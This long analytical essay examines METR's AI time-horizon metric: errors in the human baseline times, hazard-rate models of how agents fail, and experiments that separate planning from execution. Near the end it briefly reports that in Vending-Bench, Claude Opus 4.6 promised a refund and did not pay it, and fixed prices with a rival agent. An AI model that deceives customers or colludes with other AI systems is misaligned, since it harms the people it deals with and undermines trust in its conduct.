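Skilled newcomers with the same instructions still differ a lot in speed. In its March 2026 analysis, METR used tasks that more than one person had finished to estimate that 80% of single successful attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of the task's true length. A two-hour task could easily be recorded as 40 minutes or six hours. METR also compared researchers' estimates with the times that baseliners later recorded, and found that 80% of the estimates were within a factor of 4 of the true length. Under METR's assumptions about the noise, 80% of three-person averages would be within a factor of about 1.8.

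Random errors don't simply cancel out, because they distort the top of the scale. The tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to include many whose times came out too high, which makes the strongest models' 50% horizons too long. METR tried two ways of correcting for this. Capping every task at eight hours lowered recent models' horizons by 10–15%. For the second method, it added artificial noise to the task lengths, watched how the horizons changed, and extrapolated backwards to what they would be with no noise at all. This cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR treats such figures cautiously. Its rough estimate for the leading models is a reduction of 30%, but it can't rule out anything from zero to 60%. (The choice of curve matters about as much.)

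Excluding failed attempts, by contrast, tends to make task lengths too short. Kwa and colleagues collected 558 human attempts at the longer tasks, those from HCAST and RE-Bench, and only 286 succeeded. METR calculates task lengths from the successes alone because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. But if one person finishes in two hours and two others give up after five, two hours is probably too low, since each failure is some evidence that the task takes longer than five hours. The METR author agrees that counting failures this way would increase the task lengths.

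In a reanalysis published on 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises models' horizons by 28–47%. METR's rough correction for noise lowers them by about as much. The two corrections might nearly cancel, but they come from separate analyses and may not combine so neatly.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* takes human failures into account by estimating the longest tasks on which a model is more reliable than the human baseliners. It finds that this length doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. METR gives its data on human reliability little weight because baseliners had poor incentives to complete long tasks. This caution seems justified, because if people give up on long tasks for lack of incentive, a model can be more reliable than they are without being any better at the work.

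An error shared by all the human times affects horizons more than random noise does. ErnestScribbler calculated that if all the times were too long, or all too short, by as much as people typically differ from each other, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. A two-hour horizon could then really be 52 minutes or 4.6 hours. Doubling times would change by less than 10%, though, because such an error multiplies every model's horizon by roughly the same factor.

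An error that grows or shrinks with task length could make the doubling time wrong. For example, if METR tended to assign stronger baseliners to harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the necessary data.

### Objections to the scale itself

Marcus and Davis praise the care that METR put into its tasks, but they reject human time as a measure of difficulty. The time needed to count the words in a passage depends almost entirely on its length, while the time needed to answer a question depends on the question, the tools available and what the person already knows. They think one could assemble two reasonable sets of such tasks, one averaging 30 seconds and the other 20 minutes, with GPT-4 scoring 50% on both. GPT-4's four-minute horizon would then be an accident of METR's choice of tasks. They also ask where songwriting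 would go on the scale, given that Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon and Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for five years. Marcus referred back to these problems in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* in May 2026.

The measure doesn't cover songwriting, because METR's tasks have clear criteria for success. The objection about word counting is harder to dismiss. METR's best evidence against it is that human completion time accounts for about 80% of the variation in models' success rates, which an arbitrary scale would be unlikely to do.

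That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because METR's task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, and even a crude measure can work well over that range. Height predicts age quite well in a group that includes babies and adults, but it can't distinguish a 30-year-old from a 50-year-old. Fithian found that difficulty for AI is nearly flat across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, and in that range Marcus and Davis are close to right.

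The correlation between human time and model success may also fail on other sets of tasks. OpenAI found that the price of a job in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software work, doesn't correlate with whether a model succeeds at it. Price should be a decent guide to an engineer's hours, and the METR author still doesn't know why the correlation fails here. In its March analysis, METR calls human time "a very imperfect proxy" for how difficult a task is for a model. GPT-4's four-minute horizon therefore describes its results on METR's suite, and its horizon on another suite might be very different. This objection is weaker against the trend, because the choice of tasks doesn't explain why successive models do steadily better on the same ones.

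Witkin objects to the sample of people. The 286 successful attempts come from HCAST and RE-Bench, and Witkin presumes there were around three per task, many by the same people. METR recruited the participants mainly through its employees' professional networks and paid them $50–100 an hour, plus bonuses for success and speed. Witkin argues that hourly pay rewards people for being slow.

Bonuses complicated the baseliners' incentives. Each successful baseliner received a bonus of half the hourly rate multiplied by everyone's average time on the task, and the fastest received a further bonus of the full rate multiplied by that average. If the rate is $100 and the average time is four hours, someone who succeeds in six hours earns $600 in wages and a $200 bonus, or $800. Someone who finishes first in three hours earns $300 in wages and $600 in bonuses, or $900. So people with a good chance of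 being fastest had reason to hurry. Those with no such chance would earn $600 for succeeding in four hours and $800 for succeeding in six, which supports Witkin's complaint.

METR concedes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than its baseliners. It defends the small sample by pointing out that adding random noise to the times had little effect on its results. It also argues that because the tasks range so widely in length, even errors that vary with length would have little effect on the doubling time. The lengths span a factor of 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. If METR overestimated the longest tasks by a factor of three and got the shortest right, the true range would be 11.7 doublings, about 12% fewer.

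This defence works for the trend since 2019 but is weaker for recent years. Going from one hour to 16 hours takes only four doublings, and the same error within that range would reduce them to 2.4. Tom Cunningham of METR has made a similar point to his colleagues. Most of the longer tasks have no successful timed attempts, so if METR systematically misjudges their lengths, it could also misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025. METR has already corrected some human times, updating the estimates for 26 tasks when it moved to TH1.1 (METR, 2026).

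Witkin also estimates that about a third of the HCAST tasks have public solutions. A model may recall an answer that a baseliner had to work out, in which case human time overstates the task's difficulty for the model. In its March analysis, METR recalculated the horizons using only tasks that it had kept private. Most 50% horizons changed by 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, almost entirely because of the public RE-Bench problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the suite's public tasks. METR counts fewer tasks as public than Witkin does, so its check addresses only part of his objection.

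Other benchmarks show similar exponential trends, but Witkin doesn't accept them as confirmation. In a comment on Transformer, the publication that ran his essay, he argues that annotators guessed many of the human times in those benchmarks, and that AI companies train their models aggressively for all of them. The benchmarks could therefore share the same errors.

*The “Length” of “Horizons”* raises a different problem. People are the only capable agents we know well, so a good measure of agency should help describe how they differ. The essay's author cannot see how anyone could express the unusual productivity of Isaac Newton or James Watt as the time horizon of their minds. METR does not try to do this. Its method averages over baseliners, so differences between people become noise in the measured task length.

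A reply below the essay questions whether a measure of AI has to describe people. Its example is working memory, which limits what people can do and is a good guide to their general ability. Among aliens with vastly more of it, working memory might predict very little, because something else would limit them. In the same discussion, one of METR's authors cites the original study's tests on messier tasks, on SWE-bench Verified and on METR's own repositories. Those tests address a separate question, whether the trend holds for other kinds of work.

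The correlation between human time and model success doesn't answer this objection either, because it compares tasks rather than people. It supports using human time to rank tasks, but it doesn't show that a time horizon measures a trait that minds have to different degrees. Even among METR's baseliners, someone who finishes in half the usual time may have planned further ahead, but could equally have typed faster or already known the right software library.

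## Long tasks as chains of steps that can each fail

Agents may fail more often on longer tasks because these tasks have more steps, and so more chances to make a mistake that ruins the attempt. This explanation is simpler than the idea that longer tasks need more foresight. Toby Ord (2025) turned it into a formula in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* In his example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work will complete both Monday's work and Tuesday's only 25% of the time, even if Tuesday's work is no harder than Monday's.

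### The half-life model

Suppose that a task consists of equal subtasks that each take a person d minutes. The agent completes each subtask with probability q, however the others went, and it has to complete all of them. A task of t minutes contains t/d subtasks, so the agent's chance of success is

S(t) = q^(t/d)

Let T50 be the task length at which this chance is one half. Then q^(T50/d) = 0.5, which means that q = 0.5^(d/T50). Putting this back into the first equation gives

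S(t) = 0.5^(t/T50)

The result does not depend on d, the length of a subtask. The agent has the same chance of finishing an hour of work whether it consists of six ten-minute subtasks or sixty one-minute subtasks.

This is a model with a constant hazard rate. The hazard rate is the chance that an attempt fails in the next minute of human task time, given that it hasn't failed yet, and here it is the same in the first minute as in the four-hundredth. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so Ord calls T50 the agent's half-life. An agent with a two-hour half-life that has already got through five hours of a long task has an even chance of getting through the next two. Ord remarks that this would be a surprising property for something that reasons. (The arithmetic is the same as for discounting future rewards by a constant risk of interruption.)

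Doubling a task's length squares the agent's success rate, because 0.5^(2t/T50) is the square of 0.5^(t/T50). An agent that completes 90% of one-hour tasks should complete 81% of two-hour tasks and 66% of four-hour tasks.

An agent with a half-life of two hours has a hazard rate of about 0.58% per minute. An eight-hour task is four half-lives long, so the agent succeeds on 0.5^4, or 6%, of such tasks. Its horizon at another success rate p is the half-life multiplied by ln p / ln 0.5. For 80%, the multiplier is 0.32 and the horizon is 39 minutes. The 99% horizon is 1 minute 44 seconds. The 99.9% horizon is about 1/700 of the half-life, or ten seconds, and each additional nine in the success rate shortens the horizon by a factor of about ten.

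METR's logistic curve gives this agent a higher success rate on long tasks. With the same two-hour horizon and a slope of 1, the odds of success at eight hours are 2/8, a success rate of 20%. A slope of 1 is realistic, since METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of roughly 0.6 per doubling of task length. That is about 0.87 in the units used here and would make the success rate 23%.

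Ord drew exponential curves over the published results for six agents. They fitted some agents better than METR's curves and others worse, and he judged the overall fit about equal. He preferred the exponential because it is the simplest survival curve and has one free parameter, while METR's curve has two. He didn't test the fit formally and asked for someone to do so.

The model also explains why 50% and 80% horizons have doubled at nearly the same pace. Halving the hazard rate doubles the horizon at every success rate, so a steady fall in the hazard rate would produce both trends.

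### Longer horizons without more foresight

If Ord's account is right, an agent's time horizon can grow without any change in how far ahead it looks. For the horizon to grow from two hours to 16, the hazard rate must fall from 0.58% per minute to 0.07%. An agent could achieve this by checking each command before running it, if the checks caught seven out of every eight otherwise fatal mistakes. It could still consider only the next few minutes when choosing each command.

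But the hazard rate covers fatal mistakes of every kind, including failures of foresight. An agent could carry out every step perfectly but look only ten minutes ahead. It would sometimes make a fatal choice because the bad consequences appeared later than that. If this happened at random, once every 173 minutes on average, the agent's half-life would also be two hours. Looking further ahead would reduce the hazard rate and lengthen the time horizon.

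The formula fits a careless agent with plenty of foresight just as well as a careful one with very little, so it can't show whether the agents that reached longer horizons gained any foresight.

### Why repeated runs agree

In the simplest form of the model, an agent's half-life is the same for every task. Which attempts fail is then purely a matter of chance, so repeated runs of the same task should often end differently. But when METR ran GPT-5 on tasks near its horizon, only about a third of the tasks had mixed results.

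Chance alone would almost never produce this pattern. With a half-life of 137 minutes, GPT-5 should succeed on 63% of attempts at 90-minute tasks and 40% of attempts at three-hour tasks. If it attempts each task six times, the chance that all six runs end the same way is at most 7% for any task in that range, but this happened on about two-thirds of the tasks.

The pattern extends beyond GPT-5. Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen looked at repeated runs by 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks, and found that 83% of the sets of runs were unanimous. They would have expected about 60% if every run were an independent draw at the success rate that METR's type of curve predicts. (Even that figure is high because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given model.)

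The obvious explanation is that tasks of the same length are not equally hard for an agent. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) estimated how hard each task is for AI models and found that a sizable proportion are as hard as a typical task 22 times their length. Some of this spread probably comes from errors in the human completion times. A statistician who works with METR suggested in reply that Moss had overestimated the spread by including tasks whose lengths METR had estimated rather than measured.

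Agreement between runs rules out a single half-life for all tasks, but each task could still be a chain of steps that fail independently, at a rate that depends on the task. The table below shows an invented agent that faces equal numbers of three kinds of task. Its hazard rate is constant within each kind, at 0.01%, 0.58% and 5% per minute.

| Task length | Easy kind (0.01%) | Middling kind (0.58%) | Hard kind (5%) | Average | One two-hour half-life |
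|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 99.7% | 84% | 21% | 68% | 84% |
| 2 hours | 99% | 50% | 0.2% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 95% | 6% | 0% | 34% | 6% |

Of the tasks that take humans two hours, this agent would nearly always succeed on a third, nearly always fail on another third, and have mixed results on the rest, much like GPT-5. Each failure would still come from an independent error. In this case, the half-life describes the agent on a particular kind of task rather than the agent alone.

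The averages also fall much more slowly than a single half-life would predict. Average success drops to 50% at a task length of two hours, but only to 34% at eight hours. Most of the attempts that survive to eight hours are at easy tasks, so the averages don't show that the agent becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on.

### Does the hazard rate fall during a task?

Gus Hamilton, who reanalysed METR's data in early 2026, dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate. He fitted a Weibull curve, which engineers use to describe how machines wear out. In terms of the 50% horizon, its formula is

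S(t) = 0.5^((t/T50)^k)

The shape parameter, k, determines how the hazard rate changes over time. When k equals 1, the formula reduces to Ord's. When k is above 1, the hazard rate rises, as it does for an ageing car. When k is below 1, the hazard rate falls, so the longer an agent has survived, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute. With k = 0.6, each doubling of the time survived cuts the hazard rate by about 24%.

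The three formulas give quite different predictions for an agent with a two-hour horizon.

| | Constant hazard rate | Logistic, slope 1 | Weibull, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% horizon | 1 min 44 s | 1 min 13 s | 6 s |
| 80% horizon | 39 min | 30 min | 18 min |
| Success at 30 minutes | 84% | 80% | 74% |
| Success at 8 hours | 6% | 20% | 20% |
| Success at 32 hours | 0.002% | 6% | 3% |

Hamilton's estimates of k were significantly below 1 for every model, and most were around 0.6. This changed Ord's mind, and in February 2026 he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate. The better fit alone wouldn't have convinced him, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

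Hamilton also found that k, and so the shape of the curve, had changed little as models improved. Longer horizons came from a lower hazard rate at every point in a task. Estimates for single models are noisy, though. Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a low, human-like k because its 50% horizon was so much more impressive than its 80% horizon, but the fit gave it a k similar to that of other models, which he found puzzling.

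Choosing between the Weibull and logistic curves is difficult. Hamilton found that the logistic fitted slightly better. METR held out one family of tasks at a time and used each curve to predict the results for that family, and the two curves did about equally well. Their predictions differ most for very short and very long tasks, where there is least data.

A low k may not mean that the hazard rate falls during a task. In the invented example above, the hazard rate is constant within every task, but a Weibull curve fitted to the averages would have a k well below 1. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, simulated tasks that each had a constant hazard rate but differed in difficulty, and fitted a Weibull curve to the results. The fitted k was 0.53, lower than the typical value in Hamilton's analysis.

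Zhao also proves, more generally, that if the spread of difficulty is the same at every task length, a logistic curve with slope β can come from tasks whose true k is any value from β upward. A slope of 0.8 is therefore compatible with hazard rates that fall slightly, stay constant or rise steeply during each task. More data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish these cases, because all three would produce exactly the same curve.

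Failures on trivial tasks may also contribute to the low k. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, perhaps for reasons unrelated to length, such as submitting an answer in the wrong format. These failures make the fitted curve shallower. METR showed how strong this effect can be by changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Although this change only improved the model's results, it made the curve steeper and cut the model's 50% horizon from 12 hours to nine.

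### What repeated runs add

Repeated runs provide information that the curve lacks. If an agent has a constant hazard rate on a task, completing it twice is as hard as completing a task twice as long, so the share of one-hour tasks that the agent solves on both of two runs should equal the share of two-hour tasks that it solves on one. If the hazard rate rises during a task, the second hour carries a higher risk of failure than the first, so the task length with the matching single-run success rate will be less than two hours, whereas a falling hazard rate will make it more than two hours. For a Weibull curve, the matching length is 2^(1/k) times the original length.

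Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs. For GPT-5 on the original suite, the matching length for a one-hour task is about 74 minutes, with a 95% interval of 65 to 87 minutes. The intervals for the five strongest models in that data set were all below two hours, which is evidence against a constant or falling hazard rate. Zhao compared only runs from different batches, because runs launched together might fail together for technical reasons.

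The newer TH1.1 data are less clear. Only five of the ten strongest models had enough runs in separate batches, and three of those had intervals entirely below two hours. When the analysis used all pairs of runs but only tasks that baseliners had completed under timed conditions, none of the ten models had an interval entirely below two hours. The main analyses found no model in either data set with an interval entirely above two hours, which would be clear evidence of a falling hazard rate.

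These results could mean that each error makes the next more likely. But this assumes that a one-hour task is equivalent to the first hour of a two-hour task. METR's data can't be used to test this assumption, because they don't include the same task at different lengths. Without it, the results could mean that a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than its human completion time. Zhao proposes running agents repeatedly on longer and longer portions of the same task, and planting errors to see whether the agents recover. For now, Hamilton's fits are weak evidence that agents become less likely to fail as they go on, and Zhao's are only slightly better evidence that they become more likely to fail.

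### Recovery from mistakes

The half-life model also assumes that a single failed subtask ends the attempt. Agents can notice a failed command and try another, but the model can account for this if one counts only the mistakes that the agent doesn't repair. An agent that makes a serious mistake in 2% of minutes and repairs three-quarters of those mistakes has a hazard rate of 0.5% per minute. As long as its chance of making a repair stays the same, its success rate still declines exponentially as tasks get longer.

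Agents seem to have become better at recovering from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read a random sample of failed runs by a late 2023 version of GPT-4 and by o1, which OpenAI released about a year later. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of GPT-4's 31 sampled failures, but only 2 of o1's 32. An agent that gets out of such loops more often has a longer horizon, even if it makes just as many initial mistakes.

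People may recover better still. Kwa and colleagues also plotted the success rate of their baseliners against task length, and it fell to about 50% at an hour and a half. With a constant hazard rate, it should then be 25% at three hours, 6% at six hours and 0.4% at twelve. The baseliners' actual success rate at twelve hours was still above 20%. (Ord gives the prediction for twelve hours as 6.25%, but he halves the success rate with each doubling of length, when by his own rule he should square it. The gap between people and the model is therefore much larger than he reports.)

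Hamilton estimated k for people at about 0.37. With a 50% horizon of an hour and a half, the Weibull formula then predicts a 22% success rate on twelve-hour tasks, close to what Kwa and colleagues observed. It also implies that a person would do better than an agent with the same 50% horizon on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, which would point to a weakness in current AI. He also warns that a mixture of people with different abilities could produce the same curve. If half the baseliners had a half-life of 12 hours and the other half had one of 25 minutes, together they would succeed on 50% of 90-minute tasks and 25% of 12-hour tasks, even though each person's hazard rate was constant. Nearly all the successes on 12-hour tasks would come from the stronger group.

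The way METR paid its baseliners may also have flattened the curve. Kwa and colleagues expected a time horizon of around eight hours for people paid to work up to eight hours, but they measured an hour and a half. They consider this value artificially low because the payment scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up and move on to a task that suited them better. Someone who gives up after ten minutes fails a one-hour task and a twelve-hour task alike. Such failures lower the success rate at every length, so the curve falls less steeply as tasks get longer.

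The human curve therefore doesn't show that people recover from mistakes better than agents do. A fairer comparison would have the same people attempt many tasks of each length, with no reward for leaving early. One could then fit a separate curve to each person's results, as METR does for each model.

### Telling random slips from limited planning

Success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer. With a slope of 1, a task has to become 81 times as long for the success rate to fall from 90% to 10%. This rules out one simple connection between time horizons and planning horizons, in which an agent can complete every task that fits within its planning horizon and none that doesn't. If that were so, the success rate would drop from nearly 100% to nearly zero at that length. The gradual decline is weaker evidence against planning limits in general, because some eight-hour tasks require much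 more foresight than others, and averaging over them would blur any sharp drop.

A gradual decline is consistent with almost any cause of failure. The table compares the results one would expect if an agent failed mostly through random slips, too little lookahead or missing knowledge.

| Evidence | Random slips | Too little lookahead | Missing knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate across tasks of many lengths | Gradual decline | Gradual decline | Gradual decline |
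| Repeated runs of a task near the horizon | Mixed results | Often the same result | Often the same result |
| Where failed runs of one task go wrong | At different steps | At the same early choice, with the damage appearing later | At the same step |
| Effect of giving the agent a good plan | Small | Large | Small, unless the plan supplies the missing fact |

The agreement between runs suggests that purely random slips don't explain most failures near the horizon. When GPT-5 fails a task on every run, something about the task reliably causes the failure. It might be a choice whose consequences GPT-5 doesn't foresee, but it could equally be an unfamiliar file format. The third of tasks with mixed results fits random slips better, although an agent that only sometimes foresees a distant consequence would also produce such results.

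To separate lookahead from knowledge, researchers have to examine where runs go wrong or change what the agent gets at the start, as controlled tests of execution do. Counts of successes and failures aren't enough. Kwa and colleagues examined a small set of failed runs, and attributed 4 of GPT-4's 31 failures and 6 of o1's 32 to poor planning or a poor choice of tools. The higher count doesn't mean that o1 planned worse, because it failed on harder tasks. Its most common failure was giving up too early, which happened in 16 runs. Some of those runs may have begun with a bad plan that left the agent stuck, and a label based on how the run ended would hide that.

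## Experiments that separate planning from execution

Researchers can test whether an agent fails long tasks because it lacks a plan by giving it one. If it still fails, on steps that it can easily do one at a time, the problem is execution, which means carrying out steps that someone has already chosen. Several groups ran such experiments in 2025 on models from that year or earlier. Since then, the longest time horizon that METR has measured has risen from about three hours to roughly 16 hours.

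### A task with the plan supplied

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, built a task that requires no planning. The model gets a dictionary that gives each of 100 five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model is given a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" −31, the total after both is 57. The sequence of words is the plan and the dictionary contains all the necessary knowledge, so only execution can go wrong.

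The researchers start from a constant hazard rate, counted in steps instead of minutes. If each step succeeds with probability p and a single error ruins the task, the chance of completing H steps is p^H. Setting this equal to a success rate s and taking logarithms gives

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, H is −0.6931 / −0.01005, or 69 steps. For p = 0.999, it is 693.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
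|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% lets an agent finish tasks ten times as long, even though the same gain would look trivial on a test of single questions. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that slowing progress on short tests is compatible with exponential growth in time horizons. For example, an agent only has to raise its accuracy from 98.9% to 99.5% to go from 64 steps to 128.

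Real models fell well short of the formula's prediction. The researchers tested open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and didn't let them reason before answering. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made an error. That implies an average accuracy of at most about 95.5% per step. At a steady 99%, it would have taken 69 turns to reach that point. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, although the task requires no extra knowledge.

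Models made almost no mistakes when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two of them. Most errors came from keeping track of the total while doing both.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Accuracy per step also fell as the task went on. Two possible causes are the growing length of the conversation and the model's earlier mistakes in it. To separate them, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. When the earlier answers contained no errors, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect. As the share of errors rose, the same models made more new errors.

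The researchers call this self-conditioning. They attribute it to how language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, since another wrong total is more likely after a series of them. The effect can considerably shorten the tasks a model can complete without error. If accuracy starts at 99% and drops by 0.1 percentage points each turn, the chance of an error-free run falls below 50% at step 29, rather than at step 69 as it would if accuracy stayed at 99%.

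Qwen3 models that reason before answering were just as accurate at turn 100 when every previous answer in the record was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to solve the task rather than continue the text, or it may help that their reasoning from earlier turns doesn't stay in the conversation. Deleting old turns also helped models that don't reason, but only because the task needs nothing from the past except the latest total.

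Zhao's reanalysis gave weak evidence that GPT-5's hazard rate rises during a task. Self-conditioning would produce such a rise, but it is a doubtful explanation here because GPT-5 reasons before it answers. The effect may still matter in practice. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed agent runs on three more realistic benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, though they admit that it is hard to judge objectively which steps in those runs were correct.

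The leading models of the time received the whole list of words in one request, and each model's score was the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, Grok 4 managed 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. By the formula, GPT-5 made about one error in every 9,750 steps. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't handle more than six words. Numbers can be added in any order, so this task doesn't strictly have to be done in sequence, but a version with matrix multiplication, where the order matters, gave similar results.

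The best performer in the comparison, GPT-5, dates from August 2025, so these counts probably understate what current models can do. The researchers describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. Real tasks offer many possible actions, often have several good plans, and let people undo some mistakes. The experiment shows that execution can fail even when the plan is perfect, but not how often execution causes agents to fail METR's tasks.

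### Supplying the method for a puzzle

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,048,575 for 20.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models of early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles, with 25 attempts at each size. On the Tower of Hanoi, performance began to collapse at seven or eight disks. They then put the solution method into the prompt, so that a model only had to follow it. Performance didn't improve, and it still collapsed at about the same size.

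Supplying the method should have helped if the models had been struggling to find it, but they may already have known it, because the Tower of Hanoi is famous. Shojaee and colleagues therefore repeated the test with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle in which red and blue pieces swap places, and again supplying the method made no difference. They present this as a limit on the models' ability to reason in logical steps. Sinha and colleagues interpret it as a failure of execution, because the models follow the right plan for many moves before they go wrong.

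Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that output limits caused the failures. At ten tokens per move, the solution for 13 disks takes about 82,000 tokens, and the models could write at most about 64,000. One model wrote that it was stopping "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models succeeded nearly every time, though there were few trials.

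Output limits can't explain a collapse at eight disks, where the full solution needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit, and suggests that models stop early because they misjudge how much room they have. But Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move in the eight-disk puzzle comes at around move 40. A model that merely cut its answer short would produce an incomplete list with no wrong moves. Shojaee and colleagues did drop puzzles of more than 12 disks from their results, along with the larger versions of a puzzle called River Crossing, some of which, as Lawsen had pointed out, were impossible to solve.

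Lawsen's request for a program reverses the design of the other experiments, since the model supplies the method and a computer carries it out. Models that couldn't reliably list 255 moves could write a program that lists 32,767. This suggests that they had a correct plan for the Tower of Hanoi but lacked the accuracy to carry it out move by move. It doesn't show that they could have devised the plan, because many textbooks contain that program.

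Two results from the puzzles are harder to explain as random execution errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves on the 10-disk puzzle, but its first error on the 12-disk puzzle came before move 50. If every move had the same risk of error, the first error should come at about the same point in both puzzles.

River Crossing is the other exception. Actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. With three pairs, the solution takes 11 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically went wrong after about four, although it almost always solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, but River Crossing offers more choices at each step, and a wrong choice may cause trouble only later. Too little lookahead could therefore explain the failures. Shojaee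 and colleagues instead suspect missing knowledge, because examples of the puzzle may be rare in training data. They tested the effect of supplying the method on only two puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping.

### A million moves without lookahead

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason before answering. Their system, MAKER, makes a separate request to the model for every move. Each request contains the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. The model never sees a long record of its own answers, which prevents self-conditioning.

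MAKER asks for each move several times. It throws away answers that are too long or have the wrong format, because the researchers found that these tend to come with confused reasoning. It accepts a move once that move has three more votes than any alternative. If each vote is correct with probability p, and all the wrong votes agree with one another, the chance that the correct move wins by a lead of k votes is

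1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Suppose each answer has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong. Without voting, the system would make its first error after about 1,000 moves on average, and would have almost no chance of completing a million moves without an error. If a move must lead by three votes to be chosen, a wrong move wins about once in a billion times, and the chance of a perfect solution is 99.9%.

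The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which was nearly true here. In two runs over the same 10,000 sampled moves, GPT-4.1 mini got no move wrong both times, although one move in the full solution took 18 rounds to settle. Sinha and colleagues found that voting barely helped on their running-total task, perhaps because the voters all read the same record of earlier errors.

Twelve days would be a poor estimate of MAKER's time horizon, although a person moving one disk per second without stopping would take that long to solve the puzzle. METR normally lets its baseliners use a computer, and a programmer with one could print the whole solution within minutes. The puzzle may also break METR's rule that a task must be a coherent unit. Anyone who knows the method can work out the halfway position in advance, so a second person could start from there while the first was still working,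 and each half can be split again in the same way. Finally, a time horizon comes from a curve fitted to many different tasks, and this version of MAKER would fail almost everything in METR's suite because it contains instructions for only one puzzle.

MAKER has no planning horizon. None of its requests requires the model to compare the consequences of different moves, because the strategy already determines the next one. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy to separate execution from what they call insight. They note that it is the one language models most often suggest themselves. The system finishes a very long job by relying on planning that was done before the job began.

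So a chain of a million steps, each starting from the result of the last, can succeed without lookahead. But it needs a correct method and a way to divide the work into steps that a model usually gets right. Meyerson and colleagues say it is an open question whether some important problems can't be divided this way. In an early experiment, they had models work out how to break up multiplications of large numbers, with promising results.

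### Running a business for a simulated year

Backlund and Petersson designed *Vending-Bench* (2025) to test whether an agent can keep making simple decisions sensibly over a very long run. The agent manages a simulated vending machine, and although each subtask is easy, performance often deteriorates over time. Wang, Wen and colleagues note in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) that runs can exceed 20 million tokens, and that every model in the original test went off course in some runs after misreading a delivery schedule, forgetting an order or getting stuck in a loop.

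The current version lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a model's score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports $3,591 for GPT-5.2, $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6. In August 2026, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* reported $11,182 for Claude Opus 5, but the model earned this while competing against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, so the figure isn't strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

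Newer models run the business more profitably, but the balance doesn't show whether they plan further ahead. Claude Opus 4.6 saved money by promising a refund for an expired Snickers bar and then not paying it, and in the competitive version it fixed prices with a rival, but neither tactic requires much foresight. *AutoVend* (2026), which describes a newer benchmark of the same type, says more generally that final results reveal little about why agents succeed or fail.

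According to the same paper, a seller's decisions affect stock and cash long afterwards. A simple rule can often replace planning for these effects. If a vending machine sells 20 cans a day and deliveries take four days, the agent only needs to reorder whenever the stock falls to 80. Success then depends on persistence and execution, because the agent has to apply the rule every day for a year and remember what it has already ordered.

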